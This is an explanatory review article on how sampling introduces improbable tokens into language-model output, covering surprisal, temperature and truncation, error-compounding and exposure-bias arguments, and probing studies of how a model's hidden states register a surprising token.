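# Detecting and recovering from improbable tokens introduced by sampling in language models

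## Sampling, improbable tokens and what it means to notice one

A large language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 of them in Meta's Llama 3.1), and a separate program, the sampler, picks one at random according to those probabilities. The sampler usually picks a likely token, but sometimes it picks one that had a chance of one in a thousand or less, which then becomes part of the text the model continues.

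Researchers study whether a model's later computation carries any trace of a sampled token's improbability, whether the model can report that improbability when a user asks, and whether the text that follows corrects a resulting error or builds on it. These questions matter most for long outputs, because a 10,000-token chain of reasoning gives the sampler 10,000 chances of a bad draw, and an ordinary system cannot take a token back. Being improbable, being wrong and coming from somebody other than the model are separate properties of a token. Experiments that test one of them are often cited as evidence about another, so the definitions need care.

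### The generation loop

Suppose the text so far is *The capital of France is*. The network takes in these tokens and, at the position of the last one, computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. This is the next-token distribution, and the network's computation for the step ends here. The sampler, which is ordinary code outside the network, uses a random number to select one token from the distribution and appends it to the text. The network then takes the longer text as input and computes the distribution for the next position. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this division by defining a text generator as a model together with a rule that selects which tokens the sampler may draw, so the same network produces different text under a different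 rule.

At every position, each layer of the network computes a vector of activations, called the hidden state, and from it two more vectors, a key and a value. The software that runs the model stores the keys and values in the key-value cache, where later positions can read them through attention. So if the sampler puts *Tokyo* after *The capital of France is*, the position that processes *Tokyo* has access to both that token and the stored results of earlier positions, including the one that computed a distribution with *Paris* near the top. In principle this is enough to compare the prediction with the sampled token, but the access is partial. Attention in a given layer reads keys and values only from that same layer, so it can reach a partly computed prediction but never the final probabilities.

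Later positions do use the cache. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) let a Llama model answer a vague request, such as to think of a food, and then asked it whether someone else had started the answer for it. Replacing the request's cached keys and values with those of a request about haggis could make the model wrongly report interference, even though the text of the answer was unchanged.

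The cache has no record of the draw. The random number and the sampler's settings stay in the sampler. The network therefore receives the same input, and apart from rounding does the same computation from there on, whether a token was drawn by chance or inserted at the same place by an experimenter. Any sign that a draw was unlucky has to come from a mismatch between the token and its context. This partly justifies studying sampling accidents by inserting text, as much of the research does. But the equivalence holds only for a token that the sampler might have drawn at that point, and a sentence from another author is usually a long run of tokens that it would not have drawn.

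### Surprisal, entropy and excess surprisal

The surprisal of a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it had when the sampler drew it, S = −ln p, and is measured in nats. A token with probability 1 has surprisal 0, one with probability 0.5 has 0.69, and one with probability 0.001 has 6.9. The entropy of a distribution is its average surprisal, with each token weighted by its probability, H = −Σ p ln p. It is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability, and large when many tokens share it. Some papers write "surprise" for surprisal. Katz (2026) warns in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* that the word is used in its information-theoretic sense and does not attribute a human reaction to the model.

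*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker et al., 2024) lists a model's most likely candidates for the missing word in a sentence that defines a rainbow as the result of the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. The six candidates in the table contribute 0.095 nats to the entropy H, and the remaining 0.1% of the probability adds a little more, so H is about 0.1 nats.

| Token | Probability | Surprisal (nats) | Excess surprisal (nats) |
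|---|---|---|---|
| light | 98.3% | 0.02 | −0.08 |
| sunlight | 1.3% | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| water | 0.1% | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| sunshine | 0.1% | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| a | 0.05% | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| moisture | 0.05% | 7.6 | 7.5 |

Excess surprisal, in the last column, is the token's surprisal minus the entropy of the distribution it came from. Subtracting the entropy corrects for how open the choice was. If a hundred words fit equally well at some point in a story, each with a probability of 1%, the entropy is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Whichever word the sampler draws also has a surprisal of 4.6 nats, so its excess is zero. *Sunlight* was slightly more probable than any of those hundred words, but its excess is 4.2 nats because the rainbow sentence left very little choice of next token.

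Asvin G. and Lindsey point out that when a model samples its own text from the unmodified distribution, expected surprisal equals entropy, so excess surprisal averages zero. They use a relative version, (S − H)/H, which is about 70 for *water*. Ratios like that should be expected on a chat model's own output. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, they measured a median entropy of 0.02 nats on text it had generated as an assistant, compared with 1.74 on ordinary web text. Almost every step leaves the model next to no choice, so an improbable token stands out.

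### Temperature and truncation

In *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) trace the probability of unlikely tokens like *water* to training. The training loss for each word that occurs is its surprisal, which grows without limit as the word's predicted probability approaches zero. A model that gave no probability to unexpected words would incur an enormous loss the first time one occurred, so it learns to give every word some probability. Hewitt and colleagues idealise the result as a mixture of mostly the true distribution of the language and a little of a nearly uniform one. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had already used the name "unreliable tail" for the tens of thousands of tokens that each have a tiny probability but together come up too often.

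Samplers have several ways to avoid improbable tokens. The oldest is temperature, a number T by which the sampler divides every logit before the softmax. This raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the power 1/T. In the rainbow sentence, *light* is about 983 times as probable as *water*. At T = 0.5 the ratio becomes roughly 966,000, and the sampler almost never picks *water*. At T = 3 the ratio falls to about ten, with *light* at 34.4% and *water* at 3.4%. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) reports that common defaults lie between 0.6 and 1.0. The OpenAI and Anthropic APIs listed a default of 1.0 in July 2026.

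Truncation removes the tail entirely. Top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, often 0.9. Min-p, from Nguyen and colleagues, keeps each token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction, such as a tenth, of the top token's. In the rainbow sentence at T = 1, both rules keep only *light*. At T = 3, min-p keeps *light* and *sunlight*, while top-p also keeps *water*, because the higher temperature flattens the distribution and more tokens are needed to reach 90%. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, counted the tokens each rule kept across ten models. As temperature rose from 1 to 2, the median count grew from 2 to about 90,000 under top-p and from 1 to 14 under min-p. These counts apply when the sampler applies temperature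 before truncation, as most software does. If it truncates first, temperature doesn't change which tokens are kept.

At high temperature, the choice of truncation rule can determine whether the text is readable. Nguyen and colleagues reported that Mistral 7B at T = 1.5 solved 18.4% of grade-school maths problems with min-p and 0.7% with top-p. At ordinary temperatures, the benefit is hard to detect. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, tuned every sampler equally and found min-p largely indistinguishable from the others on the same kind of problem. Roush and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the min-p paper, report that most samplers perform about the same at temperature 1. La Rosa compared truncation with plain sampling on six models that tolerate high temperatures well and found no reliable gain from truncation at 0.7 or 1.0. The largest difference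 was 3.3 points, though with fifty questions per task, the data can't rule out a difference of up to 9 points.

That null result, in which cutting off the tail barely changed accuracy, suggests that the improbable tokens allowed by plain sampling seldom determine the answer on such tasks. These tokens may be harmless, or the model may recover from them. La Rosa's experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

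Truncation also discards good tokens. Finlayson and Koller (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proved that a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero probability in the true language, but that any such threshold must also discard some tokens with nonzero true probability. In an example from Hewitt and colleagues, GPT-2 gives *is* a 96% probability after *My name*, so a top-p of 0.95 excludes *was*. Garcés Arias and colleagues ran five open models over books, news and encyclopaedia articles and measured how often truncation would have excluded the human writer's next token. Top-p at 0.9 excluded it about 8% of the time, and keeping only the ten most probable tokens excluded it about 18% of the time.

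### How many get through

Suppose that at every step, tokens with probabilities below 0.001 each together hold 1% of the total probability. A sampler without truncation would then draw an average of five such tokens in a 500-token text. The chance of drawing none would be 0.99 to the power 500, or about 0.7%.

Measurements fall on both sides of the assumed 1%. The retained probability that Garcés Arias and colleagues report for their five models on human text implies that about 6% of the probability lies on tokens with a probability below 0.0009, and about 4% on tokens below 0.0003. At 6%, a 500-token text would contain about thirty such tokens. When a chat model continues its own answer, the share must be far smaller at most steps, because the median entropy is 0.02 nats. If we assume a share of 0.1%, about three in five 500-token texts would contain no such token, while a 10,000-token reasoning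 trace would contain about ten.

### Improbable is not the same as wrong

*Sunshine* and *water* have the same probability in the rainbow sentence, so they also have the same surprisal and excess surprisal. A threshold on either quantity therefore cannot separate *sunshine*, which leaves the definition true, from *water*, which makes it false.

Much of what samplers draw from the tail appears to be harmless substitutions like *sunshine*. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) sorts the low-probability tokens that recur in reasoning traces into two groups: interchangeable words such as *Okay*, *Alright* and *Just*, and words of doubt such as *confuse* and *misunderstood*. *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) finds that the frequent tokens with the lowest average probability are mostly generic content words, while operators, brackets and variable names,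 where one slip can ruin a solution, are among those with the highest. Both observations cover only frequent tokens, so they would miss a rare but disastrous one.

An improbable token can also lead to a different continuation that is just as good. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solve grade-school maths problems and fixed the first word of each solution at a chosen rank in the model's own distribution. The most probable opener had a mean probability of 0.653 and led to a correct answer 87.69% of the time. The twentieth had a mean probability of 0.000013 and led to a correct answer 85.41% of the time. In one problem the nineteenth and twentieth openers were *Convert* and *Initially*, and both solutions reached the right number. The texts that followed low-ranked openers differed more in meaning than those from standard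 sampling, so the openers were not just synonyms. The experiment is limited as evidence about unlucky sampling in general, because the researchers chose the token's rank, although they took the token from the model's own distribution, and because a first word comes before any reasoning it could derail. For tokens further into a text, *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) distinguishes useful low-probability tokens such as *wait* and *however* from noise such as *ere* and *trans*.

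At temperature 1, the sampler would draw *water* about once in a thousand runs, and the output would then contain a false claim that appears in almost none of the other runs. *Water* is an unlucky token in the strict sense because it is both improbable and wrong. Some evidence suggests that such tokens matter in mathematics. La Rosa cites work by Troshin and colleagues that attributes losses at high temperature to wrong tokens at a few critical positions.

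Conversely, a wrong token can have a high probability. Suppose a model gives 90% to *Sydney* and 5% to *Canberra* after *The capital of Australia is*. *Sydney* then has a surprisal of 0.1 nats and *Canberra* 3.0, so a detector that flags high surprisal would miss the error and flag the right answer. Models also make mistakes under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token and so rules out unlucky draws. A right answer can even lose the top rank merely because, as Katz notes, its probability is divided among variants such as *Paris* and *PARIS*.

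It is harder to say how many mistakes have a source other than an unlucky token, but one result from La Rosa suggests that a large share do. Six of his thirteen models lost between 17 and 38 points on a multiple-choice test when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, but the proportion of runs that stated a wrong answer did not rise. The loss came from runs that never reached an answer or ran on to the length limit. If unlucky tokens were the usual source of confident wrong answers, the higher temperature should have produced more of them. This inference is not certain, because some of the runs that failed to give an answer might otherwise have given a wrong one.

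### Four things that "noticing" can mean

When people notice a slip of the tongue, they usually feel a jolt, hesitate, can say what went wrong, and correct it. Researchers can measure the counterparts of these reactions separately in a language model, where they may not occur together.

In the weakest sense, a model notices an improbable token if its hidden states contain information about the token's improbability. After *water*, a researcher could work out from the activations that the token had been improbable. Asvin G. and Lindsey found information of this kind in a Llama model. This alone doesn't show that the model uses the information, since a network can carry a quantity that has no effect on its output.

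A second sense of noticing is that the next-token distribution changes. Every token changes it (*water* makes *droplets* more likely, however probable *water* itself was), so the change has to depend on the token's improbability and not just on which word it is. Asvin G. and Lindsey tested for this by appending a very likely token (*were*), a fairly likely one (*lived*) or a more surprising one (*built*) to the same context and measuring the entropy of the next-token distribution.

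The model may also be able to report a slip when asked whether its last sentence contains one, or whether another party wrote part of it. The answer is itself sampled text, and it may reflect the wording of the question or a general tendency to admit fault. Such reports count as noticing only if the model makes them more often when there was a slip than when there was none.

Finally, the text may repair the error. It can do so openly, as in "dispersion of water, or rather of light in water droplets", or without comment, if the next sentence describes how light bends inside a raindrop. Silent repair need not involve detection, because the rest of the context still favours the correct account and may outweigh one stray word. An open correction may also follow a sentence that had nothing wrong with it.

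There is direct evidence that two of these senses can rely on different internal representations. In their cache experiment, Asvin G. and Lindsey split the effect of the overwritten keys and values into a component along the model's internal representations of surprisal and entropy, and a remainder. Adding only the first component did not change the model's verdict about interference, while adding only the remainder reproduced the full effect. So in that model the verbal report did not depend on the representations of surprisal, even though other tests in the same paper showed that those representations influenced the next distribution. The experiment concerned answers that strayed from an intended topic, so it is still unknown whether a report about a single unlucky token would also be independent of those representations.

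## Theory and early measurements: when errors compound and when text recovers

If nothing repairs errors, even a tiny error rate could ruin an answer of several thousand tokens. This is the premise of an influential argument that today's kind of language model cannot be reliable in long answers.

### The exponential argument

The argument's best-known proponent is Yann LeCun, a deep-learning researcher at New York University who also worked at Meta when he made it. In *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, LeCun (2025) pictures all possible token sequences as a tree and the correct answers as a subtree. Each token has probability e of taking the text out of the subtree. If errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. For e = 0.001, this probability is 0.90 at 100 tokens, 0.37 at 1,000 and 0.00005 at 10,000. LeCun calls the problem unfixable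 without a major redesign.

In slides for an earlier talk, LeCun (2024) gave the same formula without mentioning independence, but in an interview that year (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*) he called independence "a very strong assumption". Fridman asked whether the truth, which should be well represented in the training data, might help a text recover. LeCun said no, arguing that fine-tuning can cover perhaps 80% of the questions people ask but that the remaining prompts are far too numerous. This answer applies to errors in mid-text only if an error leaves the model in a context as unfamiliar as a strange prompt. Even then, a text can depart from the training distribution and still be coherent and true, as a contributor to the forum discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* argues.

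Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and lists its premises: every token carries the same risk, errors are independent, and no error is ever repaired. Independence matters least, because with or without it, the probability of still being correct after n tokens is a product of factors 1 − eₜ, where eₜ is the chance of going wrong at token t given that nothing has gone wrong before. This product shrinks exponentially whenever eₜ stays above some fixed positive level.

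The assumption that every token is equally risky is easier to doubt. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes most of the risk to "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, which make up about 9% of a text. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) gives a similar share, 5–10%, and argues that the other tokens become nearly deterministic as context accumulates. But if the share of key tokens is constant, reliability still falls exponentially with length. If 9% of tokens are key at every length and each goes wrong 1% of the time, a 10,000-token text has 900 of them and avoids all errors with probability 0.0001. The argument for exponential decay weakens only if key tokens become rarer as the text gets longer. If their number grew with the square root of the length, the same text might have 100, and the probability would be 0.37. *Beyond Exponential Decay* derives several such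 cases, including one in which reliability stops falling once the text has settled its key facts. Which case applies to real text is an empirical question that the 9% estimate doesn't answer.

Whether errors are permanent depends on what "correct" means. If the subtree of correct answers contains only flawless texts, any slip takes the output out of it permanently, by definition. If the subtree also contains answers that make a slip and then correct it, most slips leave the output inside, and e is the much lower rate of errors that nothing later can repair. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explicitly adopts the strict definition. It measures quality by the distance between the output and a reference text, and assumes that adding tokens never reduces that distance.

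### Adding recovery

Allowing for repair takes one more parameter. Suppose that a text is either on track or off track. At each token, an on-track text goes off with probability e, and an off-track text returns with probability r. The share of texts off track, s, settles where departures and returns balance, (1 − s)e = sr, which gives s = e/(e + r). A text that starts on track is off track after t tokens with probability e/(e + r) × (1 − (1 − e − r)ᵗ). For e = 0.001, this gives:

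| Tokens written | Off track, r = 0 | Off track, r = 0.001 | Off track, r = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.1% | 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 43.2% | 4.8% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 50.0% | 4.8% |

With r = 0, the model reduces to the exponential argument. With r = 0.02, an excursion lasts 50 tokens on average, and after a few hundred tokens the probability of being off track hardly depends on the length of the text. The probability that a 1,000-token text has never gone off track is still 0.37, since recovering doesn't undo the earlier error. Every excursion does damage in a biography, where each sentence should be true, but a calculation that ends in a single number only has to be on track at the end.

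Some errors must also be easier to repair than others. If one in twenty is permanent, exponential decay returns at about a twentieth of the original rate. A little under 40% of 10,000-token texts would then never recover, compared with practically all of them if every error were permanent. A constant r is also a simplification, because a text that builds on its error may become harder to recover with every sentence.

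Miranda proposes fitting a two-state model of this kind to measured success rates and testing whether it does better than (1 − e)ⁿ. He is considering systems with an external checker, such as the proof checker Lean, which can reject a bad step so that the model tries again. He reports no results, and a model that continues a text unaided has no such checker to help it recover.

### Exposure bias and the imitation-learning bounds

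The two-state model takes e and r as given. Exposure bias is a hypothesis about why they might be worse in practice than a language model's performance in training suggests. In ordinary training, called teacher forcing, the model predicts each token from a prefix that a person wrote. When it generates text, the prefix is its own output. An error may produce a context unlike anything in human text, where the model predicts badly and makes another error, which makes the context even more unusual.

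The mathematics comes from imitation learning, where a program learns a task such as driving from recordings of an expert. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains the program to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation, as teacher forcing does with tokens. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) restates the classic bounds, which go back to Ross and Bagnell (2010). Suppose the learner errs with probability ε per step in situations the expert would reach, and loses one point for each wrong step. Over T steps, the probability that it makes a first mistake is at most Tε. In the worst case it never recovers and loses a point at every step from then on, for a total of at most T points. The expected loss is therefore at most T²ε. For ε = 0.0001, this bound is 100 points when T = 1,000 and 400 points when T = 2,000.

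If a mistake can lose at most μ points, the corresponding bound is μTε, which grows only in proportion to the length T. With μ = 50, the bound is 5 points at 1,000 steps and 10 at 2,000. Foster and colleagues call μ the recoverability parameter and define it as the most that one wrong action can lose *if the expert takes over afterwards*. It therefore describes the task, and a learner that has only watched a competent driver may still not know how to steer back onto the road. DAgger, the 2011 algorithm behind the linear bound, teaches the learner to recover. The learner drives, the expert labels the right action in every situation the learner gets into, and the learner trains on those labels.

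An expert writing prose could recover from nearly any bad token by adding a correction, such as "or rather" followed by the right word. A program or data file allows less freedom, because the words "or rather" would themselves be an error there. Experiments are needed to show whether a language model can recover as the expert could.

### Two measurements with opposite conclusions

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, reasoned that if exposure bias is serious, a model should write much better after a human prefix than after one of its own. They trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia articles, gave it prefixes of both kinds, 20 to 60 tokens long, and scored the next 20 tokens on standard measures of quality and diversity. They sampled without truncation, so the model's own prefixes included any improbable tokens the sampler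 drew. Human prefixes improved the scores by about 1% at most, and the improvement did not clearly grow with prefix length. Human raters scored quality at 3.61 out of five after the longest human prefixes and 3.59 after the model's own.

He and colleagues then deliberately damaged human prefixes. Text after an intact prefix scored 6 to 10% higher than text after one with its words shuffled. This advantage shrank steadily as they let the model write more before scoring, and they concluded that the model has a "self-recovery ability". In one example, a shuffled passage about the air force officer Frank Headlam ended in *Air Marshal against West April July*. The model closed the bracket and went on with a grammatical sentence about who replaced Headlam in October 1942. None of the measures tested whether the sentence was true, so the experiment shows that the model can recover from garbled text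 but not whether it can recover from a false statement.

A second test compared whole next-token distributions. He et al. used their large model in place of the human author, so that the true distribution was known, and trained a smaller, 4-layer model on its output. The small model's predictions were at most about 3% further from the true distribution after its own prefixes than after the large model's, but almost 90% further after shuffled prefixes. The model's ordinary output, including unlucky draws, therefore disturbed its predictions far less than shuffling did.

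In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) came to the opposite conclusion. They compared the original 117-million-parameter GPT-2 with a version fine-tuned on Wikipedia, which served as an approximate oracle, a stand-in for the ideal author. The original model continued 20,000 Wikipedia openings of 50 tokens each, up to a length of 512 tokens. The error at each position was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, which is the average, over the tokens the oracle would write, of ln(oracle's probability ÷ model's probability). ε is the average error per token in the oracle's contexts, and R is the total error over l tokens in contexts the model wrote itself. Without accumulation R would equal lε, so they define the excess accumulated error as (R − lε)/(lε).

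The excess was 39% with plain sampling at temperature 1, 25% at temperature 1.2 and 61% under greedy decoding. It was largest, at 70%, under beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and aims for the most probable one overall. Arora and colleagues also report that total error grew near-quadratically with length. However, the size of the excess suggests that errors accumulated but stayed much closer to linear growth than to the quadratic bound. At 512 tokens, the quadratic bound T²ε is 512 times the level without accumulation, while an excess of 39% puts the total at 1.39 times that level.

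More surprisingly, greedy decoding had one of the largest excesses, even though it never selects an improbable token. It typically failed by repeating itself. In one sample, GPT-2 repeatedly wrote that the British and the Americans had broken a blockade on 23 December. Arora and colleagues suggest that some randomness keeps a text out of such loops. If so, an improbable token can rescue a text. A low excess doesn't guarantee a good text, though, because it measures only how far two related models disagree. For example, their sample at temperature 1.2, which they count among the most coherent, describes General Grant being arrested at a fictitious "Battle of Camp Amish".

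Arora and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the informal definition of exposure bias in earlier studies, but the experiments also differ in prefix length, measures and models. The 2019 study by He and colleagues used prefixes of up to about 100 tokens, which may be too short to show slow accumulation, and measures with a fixed maximum. The Kullback–Leibler divergence has no maximum, so a few positions with extreme disagreement can dominate the average. The small model in the 2019 study had also learned from the same distribution that served as the ground truth. The 2022 study compared a general web-text model with one specialized for Wikipedia, so some of the excess error it measured may come from text drifting out of Wikipedia style. Both studies found some loss from self-generated prefixes, but neither tracked what happened after individual bad tokens.

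The metric is still in use. *DistillLens* (2026) applies a modified form of it to small models trained to imitate larger ones. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) studies models that handle both images and text. It subtracts the running total of error on given prefixes from the running total on prefixes the model generated, and reports that the gap widens with length. The gap would widen even if each token added the same small extra error, so it is evidence of compounding only if the extra error per token also grows.

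### When next-token training amplifies errors

Foster and colleagues later showed that the quadratic bound depends on the loss function used in the analysis. With logarithmic loss, which language models are trained on, the number of demonstrations a learner needs can be independent of the task's length, provided that the total reward stays on a fixed scale and the learner's class of models contains the expert. In their tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall did not grow with the task's length. Small experiments with language generation showed largely the same result, though less clearly.

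The condition that the model class contains the expert is demanding, since no network represents the distribution of all human text exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what can happen when the condition fails. It compares the model's distribution over whole texts with the true one using squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. In the worst cases, the best model in the class has a small squared distance ε², but next-token training produces one whose squared distance grows in proportion to ε² times the length, up to the maximum possible. The paper also proves that any training objective that adds up a loss token by token has this weakness. An estimator that compares whole sequences avoids it, but takes too much computation to be practical.

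These results allow for serious amplification in real models but don't predict how much occurs. They also describe the model that training produces. A proof that its texts differ from human texts by a certain amount doesn't show what happens in a single text after the sampler picks one improbable token.

### Why a perfect model could draw improbable tokens safely

If a model's next-token distribution exactly matched human writing at every position, sampling at temperature 1 would produce every text exactly as often as people write it, because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities. The sampler would still draw improbable tokens, but only as often as people use them, and the model would continue from them as people do. In the rainbow sentence, *a* had a probability of only 0.05%. An author who writes *a* there probably has *a beam of light* in mind,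 and such a model would continue accordingly. It would reproduce human mistakes at the human rate, and sampling would add none.

He and colleagues also point out that minimizing the usual training loss is mathematically the same as minimizing the divergence between the distribution of human text and the distribution the model samples from. So although the model sees only human prefixes in training, the objective already covers the texts it will generate.

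The harm in real models comes from misjudged tails. Suppose the 1% tail from the earlier calculation, which put about five improbable tokens into a 500-token text, consists entirely of tokens that no author would write there. This tail raises the training loss by −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats per token, which is little compared with the median entropy of 1.74 nats that Asvin G. and Lindsey measured on web text. Training therefore exerts only weak pressure to remove a flaw that shows up in nearly every long text. Such a draw also puts the model in a context that its training data hardly cover, so its next distribution may be wrong as well.

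### Why imitation teaches little explicit correction

A model that imitates human writing very well may still seldom correct itself openly, because authors delete their slips before they publish. A book or an encyclopaedia article seldom contains a wrong word followed by its retraction. When a false statement does survive in a finished text, the author usually believed it, invented it for a story or quoted someone else, and the surrounding sentences are consistent with it. A perfect imitator would continue *The capital of France is Tokyo* as such texts do, perhaps with the next item in a list of false statements. Transcripts of speech and forum threads do contain open corrections, and a model would presumably first learn the form from them.

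DAgger would have people write the right continuation for each of the model's own flawed prefixes, which is expensive. Reinforcement learning on the model's own output also exposes the model to its mistakes, and can reward text that recovers from them. He et al. list reinforcement learning and adversarial training among the methods proposed against exposure bias by 2019, and cite comparisons in which adversarially trained models wrote no better than ordinary ones. A more direct method, SequenceMatch, adds a backspace token to the vocabulary so that the model can learn to delete a bad token instead of writing around it.

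## Probing hidden states: how a model registers a surprising token

A network can learn to delete or correct a bad token only if its later computation distinguishes that token from a good one. The key-value cache lets the network at least partly compare the token with the prediction it made just before the token was sampled. The most direct evidence that a model makes this comparison comes from Asvin G. and Lindsey, who looked for surprisal in the hidden states of Llama-3.1-70B and then tested whether it affects the model's next prediction.

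### Sorting hidden states by surprisal

At each position in a text, they recorded the hidden state and the surprisal of the token just read, calculated from the model's prediction one position earlier. They sorted the hidden states by this surprisal into 20 or 40 bins and averaged the vectors in each bin to get its centroid. Averaging cancels most differences between the tokens in a bin, such as topic and grammar, and keeps what they have in common.

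At layer 21 of 80, the centroids formed a curve ordered from the least surprising bin to the most surprising. If the hidden states carried no information about surprisal, the centroids would lie close together in no particular order. Sorting by excess surprisal, by the entropy of the distribution the token came from, or by the entropy of the next distribution also gave ordered curves. The curves appeared in the base model (before its training as a chat assistant) on web text, and in the instruct model (the chat-trained version) on both web text and its own answers.

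An ordered curve shows that the average hidden state varies with surprisal, but it does not show that a researcher could read one token's surprisal from its hidden state. Some of the order may also come from the kind of token, because the highest-surprisal bins contain more names and content words, which are usually harder to predict than commas and word endings.

The direction of the curve depends on whose text the model reads. Asvin G. and Lindsey compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. When the base and instruct models both read web text, their directions had similarities between 0.33 and 0.74 for seven of the eight quantities tested. When the instruct model read its own answers, the similarities to the base model fell to between −0.06 and −0.38. In a control, the instruct model read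 conversations in the same chat format, but with assistant turns written by a small Qwen model. The directions were still nearly at right angles to those for its own answers, so the chat format was not the main reason for the drop.

A detector of improbable tokens fitted on web text would therefore probably do badly on a model's own answers, where sampling introduces such tokens. For the same reason, results from text by another author may not apply to improbable tokens the model sampled itself.

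It also matters how long the trace lasts, because a correction often comes some way after the mistake. When the researchers sorted hidden states by the surprisal of the token one position further back, they again found an ordered curve. So in "dispersion of water droplets", the hidden state at *droplets* may still carry some trace of how improbable *water* was. This evidence is weaker than that for the latest token. If surprising tokens tend to come in clusters, sorting by the previous token's surprisal also sorts, in part, by the current one's. The trace also seems to take a different form on the model's own text. In the paper's appendix, six of the eight curves had nearly the same shape in the base model on web text as in the instruct model on its own answers, with a similarity of at least 0.79 out of 1, but the curve for the previous token's surprisal scored 0.23. (The main text puts the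 similarities at only 0.2 to 0.5, so the size of this contrast is uncertain.)

The researchers did not test single tokens any further back. A later position may not need its own copy of the information, since attention can read the earlier position from the cache. *Internal Planning in Language Models* finds that next-token predictions depend most on recent computations, but that earlier parts of the text remain informative. That would fit a surprisal signal that weakens with distance, although the study did not look at surprisal.

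### The effect of one substituted token

The centroids do not show whether the network uses the information, so Asvin G. and Lindsey held a context fixed and varied only the next token. For a given context, the model computes a next-token distribution with entropy H. They appended one token from a chosen rank of that distribution, ran the model for one more step and measured the entropy of the new distribution, H′. They did this for twenty ranks in each context.

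Each appended token was one the sampler could have drawn at that point, so the experiment is much closer to a sampling accident than tests that insert another author's sentence.

The researchers used three sets of contexts: twenty chat prompts, where they appended the token at the very start of the instruct model's answer; fifty web passages read by the instruct model without chat formatting; and the same fifty passages read by the base model. In each set, the results lay close to a straight line:

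(H′ − H)/H ≈ a(S − H)/H + b

The left side is the relative change in entropy from one step to the next. On the right, (S − H)/H is the relative excess surprisal of the appended token. The slope a measures how strongly the next entropy depends on this excess. The intercept b is the relative change in entropy when S = H, meaning the token is exactly as surprising as expected on average under the model's distribution. The slope was similar in all three sets. The intercept was near zero for web text in both models but strongly negative for chat.

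In a context with an entropy of 1 nat, a token with a probability of 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.61 nats, so its relative excess surprisal is 3.61. The table compares it with two more likely tokens. The values a = 0.1, b = 0 for web text and b = −0.5 for chat are illustrative, not the fitted ones.

| Probability of the appended token | Surprisal (nats) | Relative excess surprisal | Next entropy, web text (nats) | Next entropy, chat (nats) |
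|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | −0.49 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 0.37 | 0.99 | −0.01 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 3.61 | 1.36 | 0.86 |

In both settings, the next entropy is 0.36 nats higher after the improbable token than after a token of about average surprisal. In chat, however, entropy still falls from its starting value of 1 nat, so a program that checked for a rise in entropy from one step to the next would miss this token. The program would have to compare the entropy with what usually follows at such a point.

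Multiplying the equation by H gives H′ ≈ (1 + b − a)H + aS, so each additional nat of surprisal raises the next entropy by *a* nats, however small H was. In the rainbow sentence, H is about 0.1 and *water* has a surprisal of 6.9. With the assumed chat values, the next entropy would be about 0.73 nats after *water* and 0.04 after *light*. This calculation extrapolates the line a long way, and the line may not hold for a token that makes no sense in its context. The paper's own example of a surprising token is *built*, which is still plausible in a position where the most likely token was *were*.

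One would expect an intercept near zero in ordinary prose. Excess surprisal averages zero in text that a model samples at temperature 1, so an intercept well away from zero would make entropy shrink or grow steadily as the text went on. The strongly negative intercept in chat therefore can't hold throughout an answer. At b = −0.5, an entropy of 1 nat would fall to 0.001 within ten tokens of average surprisal.

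A likely reason for the negative intercept is that the chat test measured only the first token of each answer. In a separate test with requests such as "Think of a food", fifty answers sampled from the instruct model concentrated on far fewer topics than fifty from the base model. If the instruct model's topic is largely settled before it starts writing, much of the remaining uncertainty is about how to open, and the first word resolves it. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that training, which rewards answers in the assistant's role, may make the model more confident in that role generally. Their data don't separate the two explanations, because the chat contexts differed from the web contexts in both format and position.

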